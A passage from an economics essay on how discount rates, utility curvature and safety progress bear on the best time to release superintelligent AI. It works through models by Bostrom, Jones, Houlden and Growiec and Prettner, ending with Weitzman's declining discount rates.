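Discounting favors delay when the gain from launch is mainly longer life, but favors speed when life after launch is sufficiently better. With 10 percent safety progress, the switching point is about 1.23, so life after launch needs to be only 23 percent better for discounting to favor speed. With 1 percent progress, it is about 3.4. The switching point doesn't depend on ρ or the initial risk. At the switching point, the best delay is the same at every discount rate. For example, it is 9.3 years with an initial risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress.

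### How much the change in date is worth

A different launch date does not always change the outcome much, and in some cases the discount rate barely affects the best date. For someone with a ρ of 3 percent who expects life to become twice as good, the best delay is 6.7 years if the initial risk is 50 percent with 10 percent progress. Waiting 9.2 years, the best delay without discounting, would lose them only about 1.3 percent of the attainable value. When safety work halves the risk every year and life gets no better, the best delay is 3.9 years without discounting and 4.0 years at 5 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent with 10 percent progress, immediate launch is best in Bostrom's tables at every discount rate he tries, whether or not life gets better.

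Discounting matters much more when the risk is high and safety work is slow. With an 80 percent risk and 1 percent progress, a ρ of 3 percent raises the best delay from 14 years to 76 if life gets no better. By then only about 15 percent of the people the model counts would still be alive, and launching would be worth only 0.2 percent more than never launching, so in practice the delay amounts to a ban. Someone with that ρ who launched after 14 years would lose about a fifth of the attainable value.

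Better quality of life after launch also has a limited effect on the best date. However good that life is, the launch threshold p* can't exceed (ρ+λ0)/(ρ+λ0+s), which is 34 percent when ρ is 3 percent and progress is 10 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it is therefore worth waiting at least 3.6 years even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because the main concern is still to reach it alive. Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years also makes little difference. Even without discounting, an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, although a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, thought that assuming a million years would favor immediate launch in all but extreme cases.

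### When extra years lose value

So far, each discounted year of life has had the same value however many a person already has. Many people would value an extra decade more if they expected to live for 30 years than if they expected to live for 1,390. Bostrom allows for this by raising a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, near the middle of the range of health economists' estimates. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by 1.67. This gives years of life the same kind of curvature that η describes for consumption.

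It makes the decision-maker somewhat more cautious. With a ρ of 3 percent, 10 percent progress and life twice as good after launch, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years for an initial risk of 50 percent, and from zero to 1.1 years for an initial risk of 20 percent. If quality of life stays the same after launch, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 93 percent without discounting, and from 44 to 35 percent at a ρ of 3 percent (calculated from his formula).

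Waiting is more attractive in this version because people keep the years they live before the launch even if it fails, and the earliest years are the most valuable. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 1.9 years. Safety work barely lowers the risk in that time, so nearly all the benefit comes from the extra time lived before the launch.

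The curvature Bostrom uses may still be too weak. He notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and under his curvature that bet is not worth taking. But without discounting, a coin flip between immediate death and 2.55 times as many years is acceptable. For someone with 40 years left, that means risking an even chance of dying today for an even chance of living another 102 years. Most people would probably refuse, in which case the right delays are longer than his. The economist Charles Jones's model of AI and growth is also highly sensitive to diminishing returns of this kind.

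### The short pause

Safety progress is unlikely to happen at a constant rate, although a constant rate is convenient to assume. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as the easier problems run out.

In one of his eight scenarios, the system already exists. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 50 percent falls to 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent after 1.3 years, but it takes another five years to reach 20 percent. With a ρ of 3 percent, life twice as good and the curvature just described, the best pauses are:

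| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

These pauses end exactly when progress slows, because p* then jumps. Ignoring curvature, p* is about 3 percent in the first phase, 12 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. A system with a 26 percent risk is too dangerous to launch in the second phase, while safety work is removing a quarter of the risk each year, but not in the third, when that rate has fallen to 5 percent.

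The recommendation of 1.3 years thus depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption about how long fast progress would last, and nobody knows whether that would be four months or four years. The general advice, to keep waiting while safety work is going quickly and the risk is still substantial, is more dependable than any of the dates. His other versions of the model change the length of the best pause, for example when death rates change while people wait, but they don't change this advice. Adding safety tests shortens the average wait in some of the eight scenarios and lengthens it in others, by up to about two years in either direction.

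He also considers a decision-maker who can choose how quickly to reach the capability. Suppose the system would normally be five years away, with a risk of 50 percent if people could launch it today and 5 percent safety progress in the meantime. The best plan is then to reach the capability immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The launch would come 3.7 years sooner than under normal development with no pause.

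The second half of that advice is much safer to follow than the first. In the model, the only downside of hurrying is losing the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. In practice, rushing could also produce a system that is less well understood, and a company that has just won a race may be unwilling to stop. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months might be long enough for a pause of 3.6 months but not for one of 1.3 years. A longer pause would need cooperation or government action, and he worries that such a pause could shift development to less careful groups or become a permanent ban.

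### People who would choose different dates

The 40-year average covers people whose best launch dates differ widely. With no discounting, no change in quality, a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, a person with ten years left does best with a delay of about four months, while a person with 60 years left does best with almost 13 years. These figures are calculated from Bostrom's formula, assuming a constant death rate for each person. Actual death rates are very low in youth and rise with age, so the calculation probably understates how long young people would want to wait.

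People whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch earlier than one that counts everyone equally. On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favor a later launch, because young people would have far more to lose from a failed launch than old people would have to gain from a successful one.

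He rejects that view because the extra years that look unattractive today usually come with illness and isolation, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence that they would value the thousandth year as much as the eighty-first.

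### Objections to the calculation

Some critics object to averaging lifespans at all. Since p can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, a commenter on LessWrong asked whether it would be right to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrifying, but for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, Bostrom's gamble is worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

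Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model is meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lifespans. The first reply is fair, but the moral distinction is less convincing when a developer knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone, which is hardly just letting technology advance. The commenter also pointed out that the problem remains in the timing model. With a 50 percent initial risk and 5 percent progress, the best launch date without discounting still leaves a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

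Average life expectancy also doesn't show who would receive the treatment. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400-year lifespan and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The go/no-go limit would still be 77 percent, although nine tenths of the population would be risking their lives for no extra years. Another commenter pointed out that a bad outcome could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to enslave the rest. The model gives every catastrophe a value of zero. If catastrophe were as bad as success is good, the 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent.

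In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally, whatever caveats it contains.

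Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit by returning to the surgery analogy, in which the patient makes the final decision but an analysis of the risks can still inform it. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, and it leaves room for requiring consent, but it doesn't answer the point about preferences. Haggstrom's 1 percent is a guess about what people would say, and they might accept more risk after thinking about their own deaths. But if their considered answer were anywhere near 1 percent, a model that favors launching at 18.6 percent risk would be omitting something they care about a great deal. One likely omission is that a failed launch, unlike failed surgery, would also kill their children and end humanity.

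Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after they are gone.

The exclusion of future people drew the most criticism. One commenter argued that it practically decides the answer in advance, and that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. (His *Astronomical Waste* took the opposite perspective, from which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.)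 He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and this seems right.

Even modest concern for future people can delay the launch by years. Another commenter reran the undiscounted model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. People now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. At a ρ of 3 percent, the same 10 percent sacrifice, measured in discounted years, allows a wait of about 16 years if life after launch is only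 longer, but about six years if it is also twice as good.

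## Growth, risk aversion and the discounting of lives

In the model so far, a successful release makes life longer or better by a fixed factor. Economists who study AI more often describe the benefit as faster growth. Growth needs separate treatment because it already enters the consumption discount rate through the term ηg, and a release would change growth.

### Why lives need a lower rate than goods

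Future goods count for less partly because people will probably be richer. With an η of 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the benefit of an extra $100 to a quarter of what it was. But a person who is twice as rich doesn't get less out of an extra year of life, and will probably pay far more to stay alive, because each dollar matters less to them.

Economists express this willingness to pay as the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American government agencies routinely use a figure of about $10 million.

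Suppose this value, V today, grows at a yearly rate h. Preventing a death t years from now is then worth

V × e^(ht) × e^(−rt) = V × e^(−(r−h)t)

so the right discount rate for lives is r − h. To find h, write u(c) for the well-being a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) for the well-being from one more unit of consumption. In money, the year is worth u(c)/u′(c). As people grow richer, u′ falls at the rate ηg, so the money value of the year rises at that rate plus the growth rate of u itself. Subtracting this from r = ρ + ηg gives

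r − h = ρ − (growth rate of u)

The ηg terms cancel, leaving ρ with a correction because a year of life may be somewhat better in a richer world. This agrees with the earlier rule that ρ alone applies to well-being.

An agency makes a mistake if it discounts future deaths at the consumption rate but keeps the value of a life fixed. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 2 and growth (g) at 2 percent, the consumption rate r is 5 percent. If the value of a life stays at $10 million, a measure that prevents one death 50 years from now is worth $0.8 million today. The measure is worth $2.2 million if the value of a life rises from $10 million in proportion to consumption, and $6.1 million if it rises at ηg, or 4 percent a year. An agency that used the fixed value would reject the measure at a cost of $1 million, although the measure would be worth more than twice that under either of the other assumptions.

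At ordinary growth rates, this mistake is small over the few years that matter most for an AI release. For a death five years away, the fixed value gives $7.8 million instead of $9.5 million. But if AI raised growth to 10 percent, r would be 21 percent, and the same mistake would reduce the figure to $3.5 million. The mistake would therefore make people seem to lose less by dying in an AI catastrophe when they expect faster growth from AI.

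Jones's calculation shows how much this could matter. He considers a 1 percent risk of extinction about ten years away and assumes that enough spending could halve it. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his baseline case, he recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, even without counting future generations. He keeps the value of a life fixed, but he discounts at only about 1 percent a year, close to a plausible ρ. Solving his model with a 5 percent rate lowers the recommendation to about 11.5 percent of GDP, and a 21 percent rate lowers it to zero.

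His own figure is far from certain, because it assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. When he varied the inputs widely, the average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in a third of cases the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very small or the spending ineffective. Either is a good reason to spend less, unlike applying the wrong discount rate to lives.

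### When release changes the growth rate

The consumption discount rate is meant for valuing small changes to an otherwise settled future. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 2, r is 5 percent if growth is 2 percent and 21 percent if growth is 10 percent. When the decision is whether to move from slow to fast growth, neither rate applies to both options.

Suppose growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent. At a 5 percent discount rate, the gain is infinite, because consumption grows faster than the discount factor shrinks. At a 21 percent discount rate, the faster path is worth 9.1 years of today's consumption and the slower one 5.3, so the gain is only 3.8 years.

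The solution is to add up well-being along each path and discount it at ρ. With an η of 2, well-being at consumption c is a constant minus 1/c, if today's consumption is 1. The discounted total along a path is then a constant minus 1/(ρ+g), and the gain from faster growth is

1/(0.01 + 0.02) − 1/(0.01 + 0.10) = 24.2

That is equivalent to the well-being from about 24 years of today's consumption, valued at today's marginal utility of consumption. The comparison requires ρ and η but not r.

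### Why interest rates don't settle the matter

One might hope to avoid choosing these values by looking at interest rates, as Nordhaus did for climate policy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why that is harder here. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Less saving pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation) in both cases. Adding a yearly extinction hazard λ to the Ramsey formula shows the problem:

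r = ρ + λ + ηg

With an η of 2, a rise of five percentage points in the interest rate could mean that investors expect growth to be 2.5 points faster, or that they expect a 5 percent chance of extinction every year. Either belief would raise the rate by the same amount, but the first favors releasing AI and the second favors delay.

Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using prices of inflation-linked bonds in four countries and professional forecasts of inflation in 89. They wanted to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This is easier because the prospect of either rapid growth or human extinction would raise real rates. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded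 that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

Later work makes it harder to infer even the date of AI's arrival from interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives because the wealthy will control more of the automated labor. This competition also raises interest rates, but it has little to do with how good or dangerous the technology is. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a newer model by Maresca in which growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20. Low rates might therefore be compatible with an imminent transformation. Even perfect knowledge of investors' expectations would not determine how much weight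 later generations should get.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant forever if humanity survives.

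If society runs the AI for T years, with λ as the yearly risk, its expected well-being is

e^(−λT) × N × u(c0 × e^(gT)) / ρ

where N is the number of people and c0 is consumption today. Both N and 1/ρ multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. Discounting cancels because growth and extinction each change every future year, starting immediately, and in the same proportion. Greater impatience shrinks the gain and the loss equally, whereas in Bostrom's model they come at different times and a higher ρ can favor either speed or delay.

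One more year of AI adds g to consumption as a proportion, and it costs a probability λ of losing a life. Write v for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep going until

g = λ × v

Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today. A $10 million life with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year, and consumption was around $40,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the AI should run until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. The curvature of utility decides how long that takes:

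| η | Growth in consumption | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility (η = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. A 55-fold increase in consumption then raises v from 6 to 10, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange. With an η of 2, further wealth soon adds little to well-being, but people would still lose everything they have by dying. Economists attribute these two values of η to Stern and Nordhaus, so their disagreement over η changes the acceptable risk eightfold here.

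If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/λ is 5, which is below the current v of 6, so society should shut the AI down immediately at every curvature in the table. Jones calls both risk figures completely made up. Nobody can tell a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one today, but with log utility, society should use the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent.

The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people. With an η of 2 and a 2 percent yearly risk, an average American would refuse to run the AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much would run it for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. A rule based on American incomes may therefore be too cautious for much of the world, although people in poor countries may doubt that they would get their share of the growth.

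### Ordinary growth and the value of a pause

Jones's first model has no growth unless the AI is running. Houlden removes this assumption in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a forum post for effective altruists. In the extended model, consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI, and the danger builds up over time instead of arriving at once. With almost-logarithmic utility, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. When utility is more curved, a planner facing 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk no longer uses the AI.

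In this version, ρ matters again. Solving the extended model with log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk shows that the best length of time to use the AI is 20 − 0.2/ρ years, with ρ as a decimal. That is 15 years at a ρ of 4 percent, 10 years at 2 percent and none at 1 percent. With an η of 2, using the AI at all is worthwhile only if ρ is above 7 percent. A patient planner is more cautious because the AI mostly brings forward wealth that ordinary growth would eventually produce, while extinction would take away the whole future.

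Houlden then asks whether a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. With AI growth of 30 percent, he finds that the pause helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises total welfare by 3.27 percent. In the cases where it does not help, it lowers welfare by about 0.4 percent.

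The finding that a pause is harmful at high curvature is doubtful. Solving the model as he describes it, with an η of 2 and a ρ of 2 percent, shows that the pause that cuts the risk by a tenth yields a gain of about 0.2 percent. He also let the planner choose the pause's length, and originally found that high curvature ruled out any pause. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind those results had found local rather than global optima, and that with corrected code a non-zero pause was best in more cases. His finding that lower discount rates lengthen the pause is more plausible, since a patient planner loses less by waiting for growth.

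### Longer lives, and two opposite effects of discounting

In Jones's second model, society adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adoption carries a single immediate probability p of killing everyone. Success raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, or produces a singularity, which here means infinite consumption straight away. It may also halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Adoption is better than abstention if p is below these cutoffs:

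| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption is worth little risk when η is 2 or more, because well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's well-being is 6 today, the ceiling at η = 2 is 7, so unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. When η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and a singularity justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values of η.

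However, the ceiling is an assumption about what money can buy, which AI might change. Houlden mentions an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products could raise the ceiling over time. A thousand years ago, even someone with unlimited wealth couldn't buy antibiotics. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the singularity cutoff for an η of 2 would rise from 7 percent to 19 percent, even with no change in the death rate. Jones's low cutoffs are therefore less reliable for AI, because its main expected benefit is new kinds of goods.

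The ceiling does not apply to lower death rates. As Jones puts it, they are in the same units as extinction risk, because both change how long people live and their value does not depend on what an extra dollar is worth to a rich person.

The effect of discounting now depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. Jones works with an effective discount rate, D, which is ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births lower D because they add people whose well-being counts, and deaths raise it. For an η of 2, total well-being per person alive today is

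7/D − 1/(D + g)

In the baseline, ρ minus the birth rate is 1 percent, so D is 2 percent without AI. The total is 350 − 25 = 325. A singularity removes the second term and raises the total to 350, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

Jones then lowers ρ minus the birth rate to −0.45 percent, so that D is 0.55 percent. The total is then 1,234 units without AI and 1,273 with a singularity. The singularity adds 39 units instead of 25, but the future at stake is almost four times as large, so the cutoff falls to 3.1 percent. With 2 percent ordinary growth, the gain can never exceed 50 units, because people would get close to the ceiling even without AI. The value of the future has no such limit, so the cutoff falls toward zero as D approaches zero.

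When AI also halves the death rate, D falls by half a percentage point. In the baseline, it goes from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. Because the lower death rate lasts indefinitely, it is worth far more with less discounting. In that case, D goes from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future 11 times as valuable, and the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

Much of that 91 percent comes from adding people rather than lengthening individual lives. The birth rate stays the same while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever. Jones gives another example to show that a high risk can be justified without this faster growth. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. If only people now alive count, with no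 births and a ρ of zero, the limit is a similar 52 percent for a singularity that halves the death rate.

A bigger qualification is that the cutoffs leave out waiting. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then to apply calculations like his. Suppose instead that safety work removes risk at the 10 percent rate from the first example and consumption grows at 2 percent in the meantime. The same balance between one more year of safety and one more year of lost benefits then gives a release threshold for each case (singularity, η of 2):

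| Discounting | Death rate after success | Cutoff for now or never | Threshold for releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unchanged | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Less | Unchanged | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Baseline | Halved | 30% | 6.0% |
| Less | Halved | 91% | 4.8% |

When AI extends life, a lower discount rate triples the acceptable risk if AI must be released now or never, but slightly reduces it if the planner can wait. A patient planner values the benefits enormously and loses little by getting them a year later. Such a planner would therefore accept a 90 percent risk rather than never have the technology, but would much rather spend decades making it safe.

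### Why some economists find almost no risk acceptable

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and reach much more cautious answers. They compare a world that grows at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over economic decisions and raises growth to as much as 40 percent. If the AI's goals turn out to be wrong, everyone dies immediately. With 30 percent growth, a planner would accept the following probabilities of that outcome:

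| ρ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

They prefer an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 3 percent, which gives a limit of 0.28 percent. They write that more patient people accept more immediate risk, but that clearly holds only for log utility in these results. Log utility has no ceiling, so rapid growth keeps adding to well-being and a patient planner has more to gain. At higher curvatures, a ceiling on well-being limits the gain, and patience mainly increases what extinction would destroy, as in Jones's model without longer lives.

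The limits at an η of 1.5 and 2 are so low mainly because they rest on a very high value of life. Their model sets well-being to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption with an η of 1.5, and about 47,000 years with an η of 2. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, based on what people pay for safety. Using his figure in their comparison, with the same growth rates and a ρ of 3 percent, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent at an η of 1.5, and from nearly zero to about 8 percent at an η of 2.

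So curvature alone doesn't produce their near-zero limits, and a reader who accepts ordinary estimates of the value of life shouldn't accept those limits. But 8 or 16 percent is still far below the 59 percent that log utility would give with Jones's figure, so their broader claim about curvature still holds.

The discount rate has a stronger effect when the catastrophe comes later. Growiec and Prettner also consider a case in which extinction is certain and its date is known. With their preferred values, the planner would accept fast growth only if extinction were at least 196 years away. The threshold falls to 118 years at a ρ of 5 percent and rises to more than 3,500 years at 0.2 percent. Here ρ discounts the catastrophe itself, so a planner with a high ρ may approve a system that is safe at first and deadly a century or two later.

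They then ask what share of its consumption society would give up every year to remove the danger entirely. Even with log utility, a ρ of 3 percent and 30 percent growth, society would give up about 87 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result depends on growth continuing at 30 percent forever, since people who gave up that much would be back at their old level of consumption in about seven years. It is a much less reliable guide to spending than Jones's estimate, which doesn't assume that AI makes anyone richer.

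### A chance of extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity

Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's risk is the same. He accepts that many people would consider extinction worse and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

In his second model, the equivalence holds even with future people included, but only because births are a fixed proportion of the population. If a tenth of people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller. Real populations have often recovered from plagues and wars, and the equivalence fails when they do.

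Another way to treat extinction as worse is to assume that each additional person adds less value as population grows, so that losing the last survivors matters more than losing the same number from a large population. If value rises with the square root of population, the death of a tenth of humanity destroys about 5 percent of the value, while a 10 percent chance of extinction destroys 10 percent in expectation. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), applies this assumption to a version of the model where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The acceptable risk is 52 percent when value is proportional to population, 36 percent when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when the added value diminishes faster still. The logarithmic version sets today's population to 1, which affects the result, so the decline in acceptable risk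 is more reliable than the specific numbers.

Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the distinction. People can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction. They suggest that any extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher ρ, which their range of values already covers. This doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their results, raising ρ from 0.2 to 3 percent makes the planner accept more risk at an η of 1.5 or 2, whereas someone with an extra aversion to extinction should accept less. Such an aversion belongs in the value assigned to extinction, because a higher discount rate also reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

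## Discount rates that decline over time

The calculations so far have used one discount rate for every future year. Nobody knows the right rate for the next century, and that uncertainty is a reason to discount distant benefits at a lower rate than near ones. Weitzman made this argument in a 1998 paper.

### Why uncertainty lowers the long-term rate

Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent, with equal chances, and will stay there permanently. The average is 3 percent, so it is tempting to discount everything at 3 percent. But the number that multiplies a future benefit is the discount factor, so the expected present value depends on the average discount factor:

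½ × e^(−0.01t) + ½ × e^(−0.05t)

The effective rate R(t) is the constant rate that would give the same factor over t years:

R(t) = −(1/t) × ln[½ × e^(−0.01t) + ½ × e^(−0.05t)]

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 2.98% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.80% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.67% |
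| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

If the true rate is 5 percent, a benefit a century away is worth almost nothing today, so 98 percent of its expected value comes from the chance that the rate is 1 percent. For benefits further away, the average discount factor is about half of e^(−0.01t), where t is in years, and the effective rate is about 1 percent plus 69/t percentage points. The extra term reflects the even chance that the rate is 5 percent, which halves the expected value only once. The term therefore shrinks toward zero as t grows, and the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

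In 2001 Weitzman applied the same averaging to disagreement among experts. He fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that allows only positive values, to the answers from his survey of economists, so the method is called gamma discounting. If the answers have mean m and standard deviation σ, the rate for one more year of waiting at distance t is

m / (1 + tσ²/m)

The discount rates had a mean of about 4 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 percent. The effective discount rate therefore starts at 4 percent and falls to 2.6 percent after 25 years and 1.2 percent after 100 years.

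The discount rate declines over time only if the uncertainty about it persists. If chance picked 1 or 5 percent afresh every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the effective rate would be 2.98 percent at every horizon. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) looked for persistence in the growth of UK consumption. The correlation between one year's growth and the next was only 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. Even with data back to 1830, they found that ordinary fluctuations in growth produced no substantial decline in the discount rate. Uncertainty about whether the economy might enter a long period of slower growth did produce one, lowering the rate by 0.75 percentage points at a 100-year horizon.

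AI could create more of this lasting uncertainty. In the earlier growth example, the discount rate for money was 5 percent with slow growth and 21 percent with fast growth. If the two are equally likely, the effective rate starts near the average of 13 percent but drops to 5.7 percent at 100 years, so the value of a distant dollar depends almost entirely on the slow-growth case. As before, this rate suits a small project like a bridge, but not the decision to release AI.

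### What it does to a release decision

Suppose a successful release would bring a benefit of 1 a year forever. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is worth 33 today. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, the benefit is worth either 100 or 20, so its expected value is 60.

A one-year delay costs almost the same either way, about 0.985, because it removes one year's benefit from the near future, where the effective rate is still about 3 percent. The future that a catastrophe would destroy is nearly twice as valuable under the uncertain rate. Starting from a 30 percent risk, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by 2.1 percentage points at a constant 3 percent, but by only 1.2 points under the uncertain rate. If safety work lowers the risk at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 2.6 years to 8.3. (These figures ignore ordinary well-being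 before release. Including it would lengthen both delays.)

Declining rates favor delay here because waiting only postpones the benefit. In Bostrom's model, people also die while they wait, and a low long-term rate makes the centuries they miss more valuable too. Running his model with an initial risk of 50 percent, 10 percent progress and equal chances that ρ is 1 or 5 percent gives these delays:

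| Life after launch | Best delay at a constant 3% | Best delay with 1% or 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, but no better | 11.3 years | 10.4 years |
| Longer and twice as good | 6.7 years | 7.7 years |

In both cases, uncertainty about the discount rate shifts the decision toward what a more patient person would choose. Someone who counts only people now alive and expects launch mainly to lengthen their lives would launch slightly earlier. Someone who counts later generations has more reason to delay, because those generations lose little from a few years' wait but everything from extinction.

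In a calculation measured in well-being, uncertainty about growth doesn't make the discount rate uncertain, because ρ contains no growth term. The rate can still decline if the extinction hazard is uncertain, or if the decision-maker is unsure which ρ is right. Moral uncertainty about ρ gives weaker support for the figure of 60 than factual uncertainty does, because there is no agreed way to put different moral views on a common scale. The figure of 60 assumes that a year of well-being today is worth the same on both views. The patient view then dominates the average, because on that view the future is worth five times as much in total. If the views are instead scaled so that the total value of a lasting benefit is the same on both, the benefit is worth 33 times a year of well-being today, the same as at a constant 3 percent. The discount rate still declines toward 1 percent, but it starts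 higher, at 4.3 percent.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

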